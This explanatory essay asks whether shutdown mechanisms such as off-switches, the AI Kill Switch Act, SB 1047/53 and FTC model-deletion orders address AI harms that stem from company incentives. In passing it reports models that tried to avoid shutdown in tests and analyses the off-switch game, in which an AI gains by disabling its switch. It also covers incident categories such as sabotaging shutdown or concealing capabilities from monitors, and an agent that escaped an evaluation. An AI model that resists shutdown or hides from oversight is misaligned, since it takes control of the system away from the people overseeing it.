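# Do shutdown mechanisms address AI risk when the hazard lies in organizational incentives?

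## What does it mean for the hazard to lie in the company rather than the machine?

Shutdown mechanisms for artificial intelligence (AI) stop an AI system or withdraw it from its users. An engineer can build in an off-switch, a company can pull a product, a regulator can order a company to destroy a trained model, and a legislature can ban a whole class of systems. All of these act on the product, which makes sense when the trouble starts there, as with a program that pursues a goal its makers never meant to give it.

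An organizational hazard is a source of harm in what a company rewards, tolerates or neglects, and it persists after a particular product is gone. As long as a company earns more from a harmful system than from a safe one, removing one system leaves it with the same reasons to build the next. It is much less obvious what an off-switch or a ban achieves against this kind of hazard than against one in the machine. Nor is it obvious how either compares with making the company pay for the damage or changing how people run it.

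### Accident, misuse and structure

The usual vocabulary comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Analysts at the time mostly sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse risk is the possibility that people use AI unethically, for instance by faking a voice to run a phishing scam. Accident risk is the possibility that a system behaves in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought these categories left out a great deal, and added structural risk, which arises from the incentives and competitive pressures around a technology. Their example is the European railways of 1914, which ran as designed and were not misused. But interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which on one reading of the history helped to bring on and widen the First World War.

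A risk is structural when changing any one person's behavior would leave the danger about the same. Accidents and misuse are different, because the harm would have been much less likely if a particular engineer or criminal had acted differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope got so steep than which skier set it off.

An organizational hazard is a small-scale structural risk. If one company's bonuses reward haste, reforming that company removes the hazard, but if the whole market rewards haste, the reformed company loses business to the others. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this market pressure in AI, where a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

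Later classifications have kept the structural category but done little with it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research agenda for artificial general intelligence, divides risks into four categories: misuse, misalignment (the system knowingly causes harm its developers did not intend), mistakes (it causes such harm unknowingly) and structural risks. According to the paper, examining the model is enough in principle for misalignment, but the other three require examining the setting in which people use it. The paper leaves structural risks out of scope, on the ground that no single technical solution is likely to cover most of them. Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and discuss company incentives in a separate chapter, among the market failures that make risks harder to manage. That seems the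 better place for them, because a bad incentive can make accidents or misuse more likely and can also cause harm on its own.

Data centers can raise households' electricity bills even when nothing malfunctions and nobody breaks a rule. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that AEP Ohio, a utility, told households to expect an increase of $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centers. Economists call such a cost an externality because it falls on people other than those who decide to incur it. Deleting a model would not lower anyone's bill for long if its owner used the same data center to train another.

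### Why real cases mix the three

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's AI example shows how hard the sorting is. On March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. By their account, the car detected her in time for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that braking off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

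*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a more mixed account. Uber's software first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It then relabeled her several times, as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, each time discarding the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. It never labeled her a pedestrian because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact and then, by design, held off braking for a full second. Uber told investigators that the delay was meant to prevent false alarms from causing needless extreme maneuvers. The safety operator was looking down toward her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the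 probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors, which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the conduct of both software and operator "symptoms of a deeper problem", according to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019).

The braking example is therefore less clear-cut than Zwetsloot and Dafoe made it. The software detected something early but did not predict a collision until very late, which was a fault in the machine. Uber's stated reason for the delay is also more ordinary than the wish to impress a chief executive. But the company did remove safeguards. Uber had disconnected the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them, and it relied on a single operator to catch whatever the software missed.

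In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Whittlestone and a co-author conclude from cases like this one that structure is a way of looking at a risk and should not be treated as a separate category. When something goes wrong, the cause is often a mixture of malice, incompetence and incentives. One reader objected to calling the Uber crash simply an accident, because the engineers almost certainly noticed that they were making the car less safe. The law makes finer distinctions, ranging from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to pure accident. The boundaries of misuse are also unclear. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as a use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from predictable human behavior. A company that can predict the misuse and earns money from it is part of the cause.

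Observing whether the same kind of harm returns with a different product helps to separate the causes. Suppose an authority removes a product and the company, with its targets and bonuses unchanged, releases a successor built another way. If a defect caused the harm, the successor will have defects of its own, but there is no particular reason for the old harm to recur. If a malicious user caused it, the harm will follow that user, quite possibly to another company's product. If the company caused it, the harm will return in the successor. If the market caused it, the harm will return even after the company has closed, because competitors face the same pressures.

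The test is rough. A successor often inherits code and training data, so a recurring harm may come from the same defect. A company may also change several things at once. After the Tempe crash, Uber restored the Volvo's safety systems, rewrote the tracking software and reorganized the unit, and a clean record afterward would not have shown which change mattered. The test's worst drawback is that it requires a second round of harm, so in practice investigators have to look at what the company was rewarding when the first harm occurred.

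### The levers

Public debate uses "shutdown" loosely for several different things, and the differences lie mostly in what the company still has afterward.

- An off-switch is a technical means of stopping a running AI system or cutting off access to it. A shutdown order is a command from an authority that a company stop operating a system or facility. Either can be temporary.
- Withdrawal takes a model out of service while the company keeps its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds a copy of the weights can run the model. The EU AI Act uses the word more narrowly, for keeping a system in the supply chain off the market; disabling one that customers already have counts as a "recall".
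- Model deletion, or algorithmic disgorgement, destroys a trained model, usually under a legal order. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, the US Federal Trade Commission created the remedy in 2019, when it told the firm Cambridge Analytica to delete improperly collected data along with "any algorithms or equations" derived from it. Regulators and litigants have since invoked deletion against models that do harm in use, an extension that Lee, in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, criticizes as often inappropriate.
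- A ban forbids a whole class of products or uses, whoever makes them.
- Liability makes a company pay for harm. Under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, and under strict liability it pays whether or not it was careless. Enterprise liability is the theory that a business should bear the accident costs characteristic of its activity, regardless of fault.
- A governance change alters who makes decisions inside a company or what the company rewards, for example by tying executives' pay to safety or giving safety staff the power to hold up a release.

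An authority can also attach a restart condition to a stop, which is a change the company must make before the product or facility may operate again.

### A worked example

A hypothetical company shows why removing a product can fail. Its product earns $100 million a year and causes $150 million of expected harm, of which the company bears 10 percent through lawsuits, refunds and similar costs. A precaution costing $40 million a year would cut the expected harm to $30 million.

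| $ millions a year | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of the precaution | 0 | 40 |
| Expected harm | 150 | 30 |
| Company's share of the harm | 15 | 3 |
| Company's net gain | 85 | 57 |
| Society's net gain | −50 | 30 |

The precaution costs $40 million a year and prevents $120 million of harm, so society would gain from it. But the company saves only a tenth of that $120 million, so the precaution would lose it $28 million a year, and it decides against it without anyone there needing to wish others harm. Bengio and colleagues make the same point more generally, saying that private firms have less reason to invest in preventing harms that fall on third parties or are diffuse or hard to trace.

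Suppose a regulator deletes the product and rebuilding it costs $30 million. At $85 million a year, the company recovers that cost in a little over four months. Its incentives have not changed, so it deploys the product again without the precaution. Society is $50 million a year better off while the careless version is off the market. But if rebuilding takes six months, society saves $25 million and spends $30 million on the rebuild, which leaves it slightly worse off than if the regulator had done nothing. Society comes out ahead only if the product is off the market for more than about seven months. A stop that allows a restart only with the precaution is worth far more, because it moves society from losing $50 million a year to gaining $30 million a year.

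The threat of a shutdown can also work in advance, if it is large enough. Suppose that skipping the precaution brings a chance *q* each year of a shutdown lasting *T* years, and that a careful company faces no such risk. While closed, the careless company forgoes $85 million a year, so its expected loss is 85*qT*. Care costs it $28 million. Care therefore pays only when

85*qT* > 28,

that is, when *qT* exceeds about 0.33 years, or 120 days of expected closure a year.

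A 30-day closure costs the company about $7 million and would not change its decision even if it were certain to happen every year. A year-long closure would deter the company only if the yearly chance of it were above one in three. Deletion with an instant rebuild costs the company $30 million each time, so the yearly chance would have to exceed 93 percent to deter it. If the rebuild keeps the product off the market for six months, the company loses a further $42.5 million and the required chance falls to about 39 percent.

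The threat of deletion depends for its effect on the cost of rebuilding relative to what the product earns, and $30 million is low for the most advanced systems. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a state-of-the-art general-purpose model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and expect the largest training runs to pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend holds. If rebuilding cost $300 million and earnings stayed the same, the company would need three and a half years to recover, and a deletion risk of under 10 percent a year would be enough to make it careful. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI training that infringes copyright, applies the same reasoning to data, arguing that taking data without a license becomes a rational strategy if the expected penalty is lower than the cost of the license.

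These figures rest on several assumptions. They treat earnings as the product's whole benefit, but users may value it at more than they pay, in which case society loses more when it closes. They assume that customers return when the product does; if customers leave for good, a shorter closure will deter. They also assume that taking care fully protects a company from closure, so the threat is weaker if a regulator sometimes closes careful companies by mistake. The formula counts *q* over all calendar years, including any the company spends closed. If *q* is instead the chance per year of operation, the careless company averages 85/(1 + *qT*) a year, and the threshold for *qT* rises to 28/57, or about 180 days. Finally, the figures keep the company's share of the harm at 10 percent, which liability law is meant to change.

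### Companies that do not calculate

The biggest assumption in the example is that someone at the firm calculates whether the risk is worth taking. Scholars of organizations call such a firm an "amoral calculator", and Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, think this model is a poor guide to how disasters happen. They draw on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after seals in its boosters failed in the cold. Engineers had recorded erosion of those seals on earlier flights. Because each flight returned safely, NASA's managers came to treat the erosion as acceptable, and in the end the engineers who wanted to delay had to prove that a launch was unsafe. The managers sincerely believed the launch was safe, so nobody weighed the lives of the seven crew members against the schedule.

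The two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, seem to have involved both calculation and drift. Boeing made a plain commercial choice when it modified an old aircraft instead of designing a new one, partly to spare airlines the cost of simulator training. The flight-control software behind the crashes then gained authority in steps, and someone assessed the change as acceptable at each step, as Barkett and colleagues recount. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) adds that Boeing pointed regulators to the system's good record in a military tanker, although the airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about.

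Barkett and colleagues see the same pattern at AI laboratories, where each model released without catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards on the next. They argue by analogy with past disasters, which they chose because investigators had documented them well. They acknowledge that such cases cannot show how often drift ends in failure.

If they are even partly right, the threat of a shutdown is weaker than the formula suggests, because its effect on managers depends on how likely they think closure is. Managers who think their product is safe will put that chance near zero. If they put it at a fifth of its true value, a regulator would have to threaten 600 days of expected closure a year, which is impossible. Drift weakens the threat of damages in the same way. An actual shutdown may work better than a threatened one because it interrupts the run of uneventful days that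 made everyone confident, but someone has to be willing to order it while the product still looks safe. Barkett and colleagues want to give that power to safety staff whom managers under pressure to ship cannot overrule.

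## What can an off-switch stop, and who decides to use it?

A company that runs a model on its own computers and serves it to customers over the internet can stop it in several ways, most of them much more limited than a full shutdown. These methods interrupt inference (running the trained model to produce answers or actions) for some or all users. Protecting the model's weights from theft requires separate measures.

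| Measure | What it stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Throttling speed, requests or computing power | Harm that depends on speed or scale | The same behavior at a slower rate |
| Suspending a user or a capability | One customer's misuse, or one dangerous function | All other use |
| Ending access | All use by outsiders | Use inside the company |
| Stopping all running copies | All use that the company controls | The company's ability to restart from the weights |
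| Securing the weights | Theft and unauthorized copying | The company's own use |

The milder measures are useful because a full stop can itself do damage, for instance if a power company depends on the model. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. Congress, would have regulators consider graduated steps, including moving such customers to a backup or an earlier version. Going back a version should remove a defect introduced in the latest release. It is less likely to help if the problem is what the AI company rewards, because the same company built the earlier version.

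None of these measures works on a model whose weights the developer has already published, because securing the original does not affect the copies that other people have downloaded. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which the governor vetoed, defined a "full shutdown" to cover only models and copies that the developer controlled. It would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off a customer who was using enough computing power to train one of the largest models. That requirement could not stop someone who owned machines on that scale.

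The federal bill applies to companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar. A developer that only publishes weights seems to fall outside it, but a firm that hosts somebody else's published model could be covered if it earned enough. The bill's Democratic sponsor, Representative Ted Lieu of California, has mostly focused on "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private. He cites advanced models of this kind as the reason for urgency in *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

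### The off-switch game

A switch is also of little use if the system can disable it. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) quotes one supporter as saying that some advanced models have tried to avoid shutdown in controlled tests.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied when a system would have reason to leave its switch alone. Their worry was that a machine built to achieve almost any goal does better by staying on, since it cannot achieve the goal once someone has turned it off. They modeled the problem as a game between a human and a robot. The robot can take an action worth *U* to the human, and its aim is to do what is best for the human, but it does not know *U*. It has three options:

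- It can act at once, bypassing the human, which is worth *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait, leaving the human to allow it or press the switch.

A rational human who knows *U* allows the action when *U* is positive and presses the switch when it is negative. Waiting therefore keeps the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with zero. Averaged over the robot's beliefs about *U*, which is what the symbol E means,

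E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two options. Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 70 percent chance of being worth +10 and a 30 percent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 1 on average (7 minus 6), while waiting is worth 7 because the human blocks the bad case. The robot gains by leaving the switch alone whenever it thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

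The result depends on the human's judgment as well as the robot's doubt. If the human in this example makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 7 − 13*e*, which is better than acting if *e* is below about 46 percent. But a robot that is 95 percent sure of the good outcome should bypass a human who errs more than about one time in ten. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off-switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of robot beliefs and human error.

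Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a designer who builds the robot for unknown customers. The designer can make the robot easier to stop by making it more uncertain, but the robot is most useful to customers when its uncertainty matches the evidence. A company that earns money from usefulness therefore has good reason to make the robot that uncertain, but little reason to add more uncertainty as a safety margin.

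### An operator who gains from the harm

In the off-switch game, one person holds the switch, and only that person's interests count. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave adding a second human to future work. They also suggest that, at the extreme, the human could represent the whole human race, but then the model has no outsiders who could be harmed. A company usually controls the switch for commercial AI, and many of the people affected are outside the company.

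An extension that is not in the paper shows why this matters. Suppose an action is worth +10 to the operator and −30 to everyone else, for a net loss of 20. The robot proposes the action and waits, and the operator approves it because the operator gains 10. The harm occurs even though the switch works and the robot defers perfectly. Making the robot less certain would not prevent this, because its uncertainty is about the operator's interests, and the operator's approval resolves it.

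More generally, let *X* be the action's effect on outsiders. A perfectly deferential robot ends up acting whenever *U* > 0, but society gains only when *U* + *X* > 0. In the worked example, an operator that must pay a share *s* of the outsiders' loss gains 10 − 30*s*, so it presses the switch once *s* is above one third. The hypothetical company pays only a tenth, so it still gains 7 and lets the action proceed.

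Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the human in their model to a company and the robot to an employee. An employee who always follows instructions reassures an employer worried about rogue staff, but not the people those instructions harm.

A designer could instead build the robot to count the outsiders' loss, so that it declines the action even when the operator wants it. But the company decides whether to train the robot that way, and it gives up 10 each time the robot declines. Alternatively, someone who does count the loss, such as a regulator, could have the power to order a stop. That person would need to find out about the −30, and the company may know the most about it and have little reason to disclose it.

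### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. It had not become law by the end of November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee and that Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted it passed before the current Congress ended.

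The bill would direct the Department of Homeland Security to write rules within 90 days of enactment. Under those rules, companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it.

Two thresholds decide which companies these are. Training the system must have taken computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices, and the company and its affiliates must have taken in at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. The hypothetical company in the worked example, with $100 million a year, would be exempt however much harm it did. Read literally, the revenue threshold would also exempt the maker of a system that went on sale this January, because the system earned nothing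 last year, even though these first months are when least is known about how it behaves. A court might avoid this by reading "such technology" as a whole product line, or the department could fix the definition, since the bill has it revise these terms every year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the California law that followed the vetoed bill, takes a simpler approach by applying its $500 million threshold to the revenue of the whole company.

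If the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that a covered incident has occurred, the Secretary may, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company must then preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records of what the system did), notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department must verify compliance by audit, inspection or other forensic review.

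A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. These terms are tough because a system that is attacking other people's computers should not keep running during a legal dispute, but they also mean that a mistaken order could shut down a product for weeks.

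The department could fine a company up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company at the revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day from the system, less than either maximum fine. A company that made more than $7.3 billion a year could in principle ignore an order and pay $20 million a day, although the Attorney General could also take it to court. The bill doesn't charge a company for the harm its system does to other people, so a company that keeps a working switch and obeys every order pays no penalty under it.

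The bill also does not set a length for an order or list what a company must change before the order ends. A Secretary might be able to demand changes as part of a "proportionate" response, but would have to work them out during the emergency. Because the company keeps the weights, it can resume as soon as the order ends. The hypothetical company would therefore avoid the $30 million cost of rebuilding and lose only its earnings while closed.

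### What supporters expect from it

Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*, argues that an emergency is the wrong time to invent a procedure. In Lieu's example, officials had no better tool in June 2026 than an export-control law, and their use of it took two Anthropic models offline. Regulators can already order dangerous food, toys and cars off the market, and Lieu sees no reason to exempt AI. Lieu also stresses that the response would be graduated, with shutdown as the last resort. The bill's wording is looser, since it calls for proportionate action but doesn't require the Secretary to try milder measures first.

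The best argument for an off-switch is speed. If a runaway system is copying itself or breaking into more computers every hour, and the damage doubles each day, then stopping it a day sooner halves the total. Courts are too slow for this. Compensation paid years later would not undo the spread, and it may never be paid if the harm exceeds the company's assets. A working off-switch is worth having against this kind of harm even if the company's incentives are terrible.

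Most organizational harm builds up more steadily. In the worked example, society loses $50 million a year from the careless product, so shutting it down a day sooner saves only about $137,000. Whether the product comes back unchanged matters more than how quickly it is shut down.

The 15-day reporting deadline is hard to reconcile with the argument from speed. A government that learns of an incident two weeks after it happens will mostly be deciding whether to restart a system the company has already stopped, or whether to stop one that has already done its damage. Some incidents will become public well before then. California's SB 53 also sets a 15-day limit, but requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

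The duty to preserve weights and telemetry seems more valuable than the stop itself when the hazard is organizational. Investigators with the weights can rerun the system under the same conditions to see whether it repeats the behavior, which helps distinguish a defect from one-off misuse. Similar records let investigators time the software's decisions in the Tempe crash.

To find out why a company designed a system as it did, investigators need other records, such as bonus plans, release deadlines and the warnings that managers overruled. The bill does not mention these in its preservation duty, but it lets the department subpoena documents and testimony. The public might see little of what investigators find. Nonpublic information that a company submits would be exempt from freedom-of-information laws, and the Secretary's report to Congress must cover the incident, the order and the company's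 name but need not explain the cause.

In the statement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network supports the bill by comparing it to the brakes that let cars go fast. He predicts that developers with good controls will "ship faster" and enter "higher-stakes markets". He is probably right, and faster deployment is welcome if the switch stops most of what could go wrong. If the switch stops runaway systems but not intended harms, faster deployment will bring more of those harms.

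### Harm that the company intended

The Secretary can issue an order only after a covered incident, and the bill counts four kinds of event:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend, and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
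- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Almost everything on the list involves a machine doing something its makers did not want. Rozen (2026), in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, likewise describes loss of control as a risky action that the developer did not intend. The list appears to exclude harm from a system that works as the company intended.

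Suppose a company sells health insurers a system tuned to reject a fixed share of claims, and dozens of patients with valid claims die for lack of treatment. The bill's test is whether the system's conduct was intended, and the company wanted the system to reject claims. Even if nobody intended the deaths, this would not be a covered incident, so there could be no emergency order. In the formula from the worked example, the yearly chance *q* of a shutdown for this kind of harm is zero, so a longer closure would not deter the company.

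Careless companies are a harder case. Suppose a company releases a medical chatbot knowing that one answer in a thousand is dangerously wrong. The company accepted that error rate but did not intend any particular wrong answer, so the Secretary could reasonably call the wrong answers unintended conduct and act once ten people had died. The bill can therefore cover an organizational hazard when a company's carelessness causes a malfunction and enough people are hurt. The Tempe crash would probably not have qualified even if Uber's car had met the other thresholds, because it killed only one person and the braking delay was part of the design.

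The item on interference does not specify who interferes, so it may cover more than its drafters meant. It might apply to an executive who blocked a lawful shutdown as well as to a model that did so. It would then cover behavior inside the company, though only behavior concerning the switch.

There are decent reasons for keeping the list narrow. If officials could close any product whose intended effects they considered harmful, an administration could easily abuse that power against a chatbot whose political answers annoyed it. Consumer law and the courts also exist to deal with deliberate harm, and they allow time for a hearing. Monique Bhargava, a technology lawyer interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, thinks the bill is mainly about rogue AI. If she is right, the gap is a choice about scope. That choice is harder to reconcile with the sponsors' claim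 that the bill also deals with models that have "insufficient guardrails", because the bill covers weak safeguards only once they lead to something on the list.

### Incidents that begin in tests

Covered incidents must also take place "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and under the bill's definition it must happen in a controlled environment. The exclusion makes some sense, because good testers try to provoke bad behavior, and a company that risked a shutdown whenever they succeeded would have a strong reason to test less.

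It is unclear whether the emergency power applies when a system escapes a test. The breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, came days before the bill and helped prompt it, but the breach began during an internal OpenAI evaluation. One could argue that the test ends once the system leaves the controlled environment, so the power covers any harm it then does to outsiders. One could also argue that the whole episode was "other structured testing", a phrase the bill does not define, and is therefore exempt. Under this second reading, a company has an incentive to call risky internal work a test, and the emergency power does not protect the people whose computers that work damages.

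A second obstacle is that the bill covers only systems that a company offers to third parties. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the agent in the breach as a combination of OpenAI's GPT and an unreleased model from the same company. The department might be able to act on the released part, but an incident involving only an unreleased model would fall outside the bill. The sponsors nevertheless present the breach as a problem that their bill addresses. Congress could remove both obstacles by limiting the exclusion to behavior that stays inside the test environment and extending the rules to models that a company uses only internally.

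SB 53 comes closer to this. It counts a model deceiving its developer as a critical incident, unless the deception occurs in an evaluation designed to produce it. Its other kinds of critical incident, including a loss of control that causes death or injury, have no exception for testing. Large developers must also report regularly on catastrophic risks from internal use. But these provisions only require reporting, and SB 53 does not give anyone an off-switch.

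### California and the European Union

The federal bill requires a company to have an off-switch but does not require it to use the switch before an order arrives. SB 1047 would have required a developer to specify in detail when it would shut a model down and to make senior staff responsible for following that plan. The company would still have made the first decision, but it would have found it harder to improvise under commercial pressure. The bill would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Several of these harms would have counted even if the developer had not intended what the model did.

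Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Newsom (2024) argued that rules for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, more specialized models might be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. Both objections apply to the Kill Switch Act, which uses the same $100 million figure for training costs.

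California enacted SB 53 a year later without the shutdown requirement, which critics had called technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law instead requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, describe their internal governance and how they secure unreleased weights, report serious incidents, and refrain from punishing employees who raise concerns. Penalties are capped at $1 million per violation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) called the measure a "very light-touch approach". A law about internal governance and whistleblowers still addresses what a company rewards and tolerates more directly than a law about switches does, but this one is weak because a large developer can easily afford the penalties.

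Regulators could in principle use the EU AI Act against a model that works exactly as its provider intended, because the Act doesn't require them to show that its makers lost control of it. *Article 93* lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it where necessary and appropriate. The Commission can also ask for mitigation measures if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk.

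*Article 83* requires national authorities to give providers of high-risk systems a deadline to correct certain formal failures, such as missing technical documents, incorrect safety markings or absence from the EU's database. If a provider misses the deadline, the authorities must restrict, prohibit, recall or withdraw the system. This requirement works much like a restart condition, except that the company can meet it before the product has to stop. A provider can correct these failures without changing what it pays its staff to do.

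## Does ordering a company to delete a model deter it?

Deletion, unlike an off-switch, destroys a model's weights, so a company that wants the model back has to pay to retrain it. Whether this makes companies more careful depends on the cost of retraining and how likely they think a deletion order is.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has used the remedy regularly. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) cites ten orders between November 2019 and January 2025. Three were against the data brokers X-Mode, Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics, and the other seven were against better-known companies.

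| Company and year | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete besides the data |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Took personal data from Facebook users after telling them it collected nothing that identified them | Algorithms for targeting political and commercial advertisements |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Misled users of a photo-storage app about face recognition, and kept photos after they deactivated their accounts | Face-recognition models |
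| WW International (formerly Weight Watchers), 2022 | Collected children's data unlawfully through a weight-loss app | Any model built from the data |
| Ring, 2023 | Mishandled video from customers' home cameras | Any model built by reviewing and labeling the video |
| Edmodo, 2023 | Broke children's privacy law with its education software | Any model built from the data |
| Rite Aid, 2024 | Used face recognition that wrongly flagged customers as criminals | Any model derived from customers' photos and videos |
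| Avast, 2024 | Sold browsing data after promising to block online tracking | Any model or software built from the data |

The orders use much the same wording to require a company to delete the data it misused, and then "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" that data. The FTC does not have to show that the data improved the model or that the model hurt anyone. Ring's order exempted cases where deletion was technically infeasible. The FTC settles nearly all its privacy cases, and when Wilf-Townsend wrote, no court had ruled on whether the agency has the power to order deletion.

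### Why the FTC turned to deletion

Before 2019 the FTC typically fined a company that misused data, and sometimes made it destroy the data. Neither step changes a model already trained on the data. In 2019 the agency fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube, and fined Facebook $5 billion in a case that involved face recognition, but it let both companies keep the technology they had built. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, dissented in both cases, and wrote in the Google case that the fine would not reverse the "increased value" of YouTube's prediction algorithm. When the FTC made Everalbum delete its models, Chopra called the decision "an important course correction".

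In April 2021 the Supreme Court took away one of the FTC's main ways of recovering money. It held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the provision the agency had used to make wrongdoers hand over past profits allows only forward-looking orders. Margot Kaminski, who reviewed Wilf-Townsend's article for Jotwell, suggests that commissioners may have been building a replacement as their other tools disappeared. That could explain why the FTC came to use deletion more often, but not why it started, because the Cambridge Analytica order and the Everalbum settlement came before the ruling. The FTC could also still obtain money in some cases. The WW and Edmodo orders included civil penalties, and Avast had to pay $16.5 million.

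Wilf-Townsend thinks the FTC can still order deletion after the ruling because deletion takes no money and applies to the model's future use. The remedy's other name, algorithmic disgorgement, is therefore awkward for the FTC, because the Court had just ruled out disgorgement of past profits.

### What deletion takes away

A company that takes data unlawfully usually wants to build something with it, so if it has to delete only the data, it keeps much of what it wanted. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and a former FTC adviser, says in CyberScoop's *The FTC's biggest AI enforcement tool?* that a $5 million fine means nothing to big technology firms, but "the data and the models are where the money is".

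Deleting a model also stops the harm it would otherwise keep causing. Wilf-Townsend cites Google researchers who extracted more than 10,000 verbatim pieces of training data from ChatGPT. A model can also be used to infer someone's health or religion even if that person's data was never in the training set. A company fined for collecting the data can keep using the model, and will as long as the model earns money.

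Regulators who order deletion also don't have to put a dollar value on the harm, which is especially hard in privacy cases because courts often refuse to do it. Wilf-Townsend accepts that a large enough fine could deter just as well, but sees no particular reason to expect existing damages to be that large.

Deletion orders may also change how a company keeps its records. Ben Winters, then a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, told CyberScoop that a company unable to trace which data went into which model will probably have to delete more. That gives managers a reason to track where their data comes from, though it doesn't address what the finished product does to people.

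Because a deletion order sets no dollar amount, the penalty may be far larger or smaller than the harm the company did or the profit it made from breaking the law. The order costs the company whatever it takes to replace the model, plus the earnings it misses in the meantime. A startup could lose its only asset over a minor breach, while a rich company whose model is cheap to replace could easily absorb the penalty for a serious one.

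### The "no bad bytes" problem

Wilf-Townsend mostly worries about penalties that are too large. Under the FTC's wording, a company must delete the whole model if the training set contains any unlawful data, which Wilf-Townsend calls a "no bad bytes" rule. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. The complete works of Shakespeare come to about 1.2 million tokens, which would be about 0.000009 percent of that total. If training on Shakespeare, or even on a single 500-word blog post, had been unlawful, the rule would require OpenAI to destroy GPT-4, even though the model could probably write code and translate about as well without that text.

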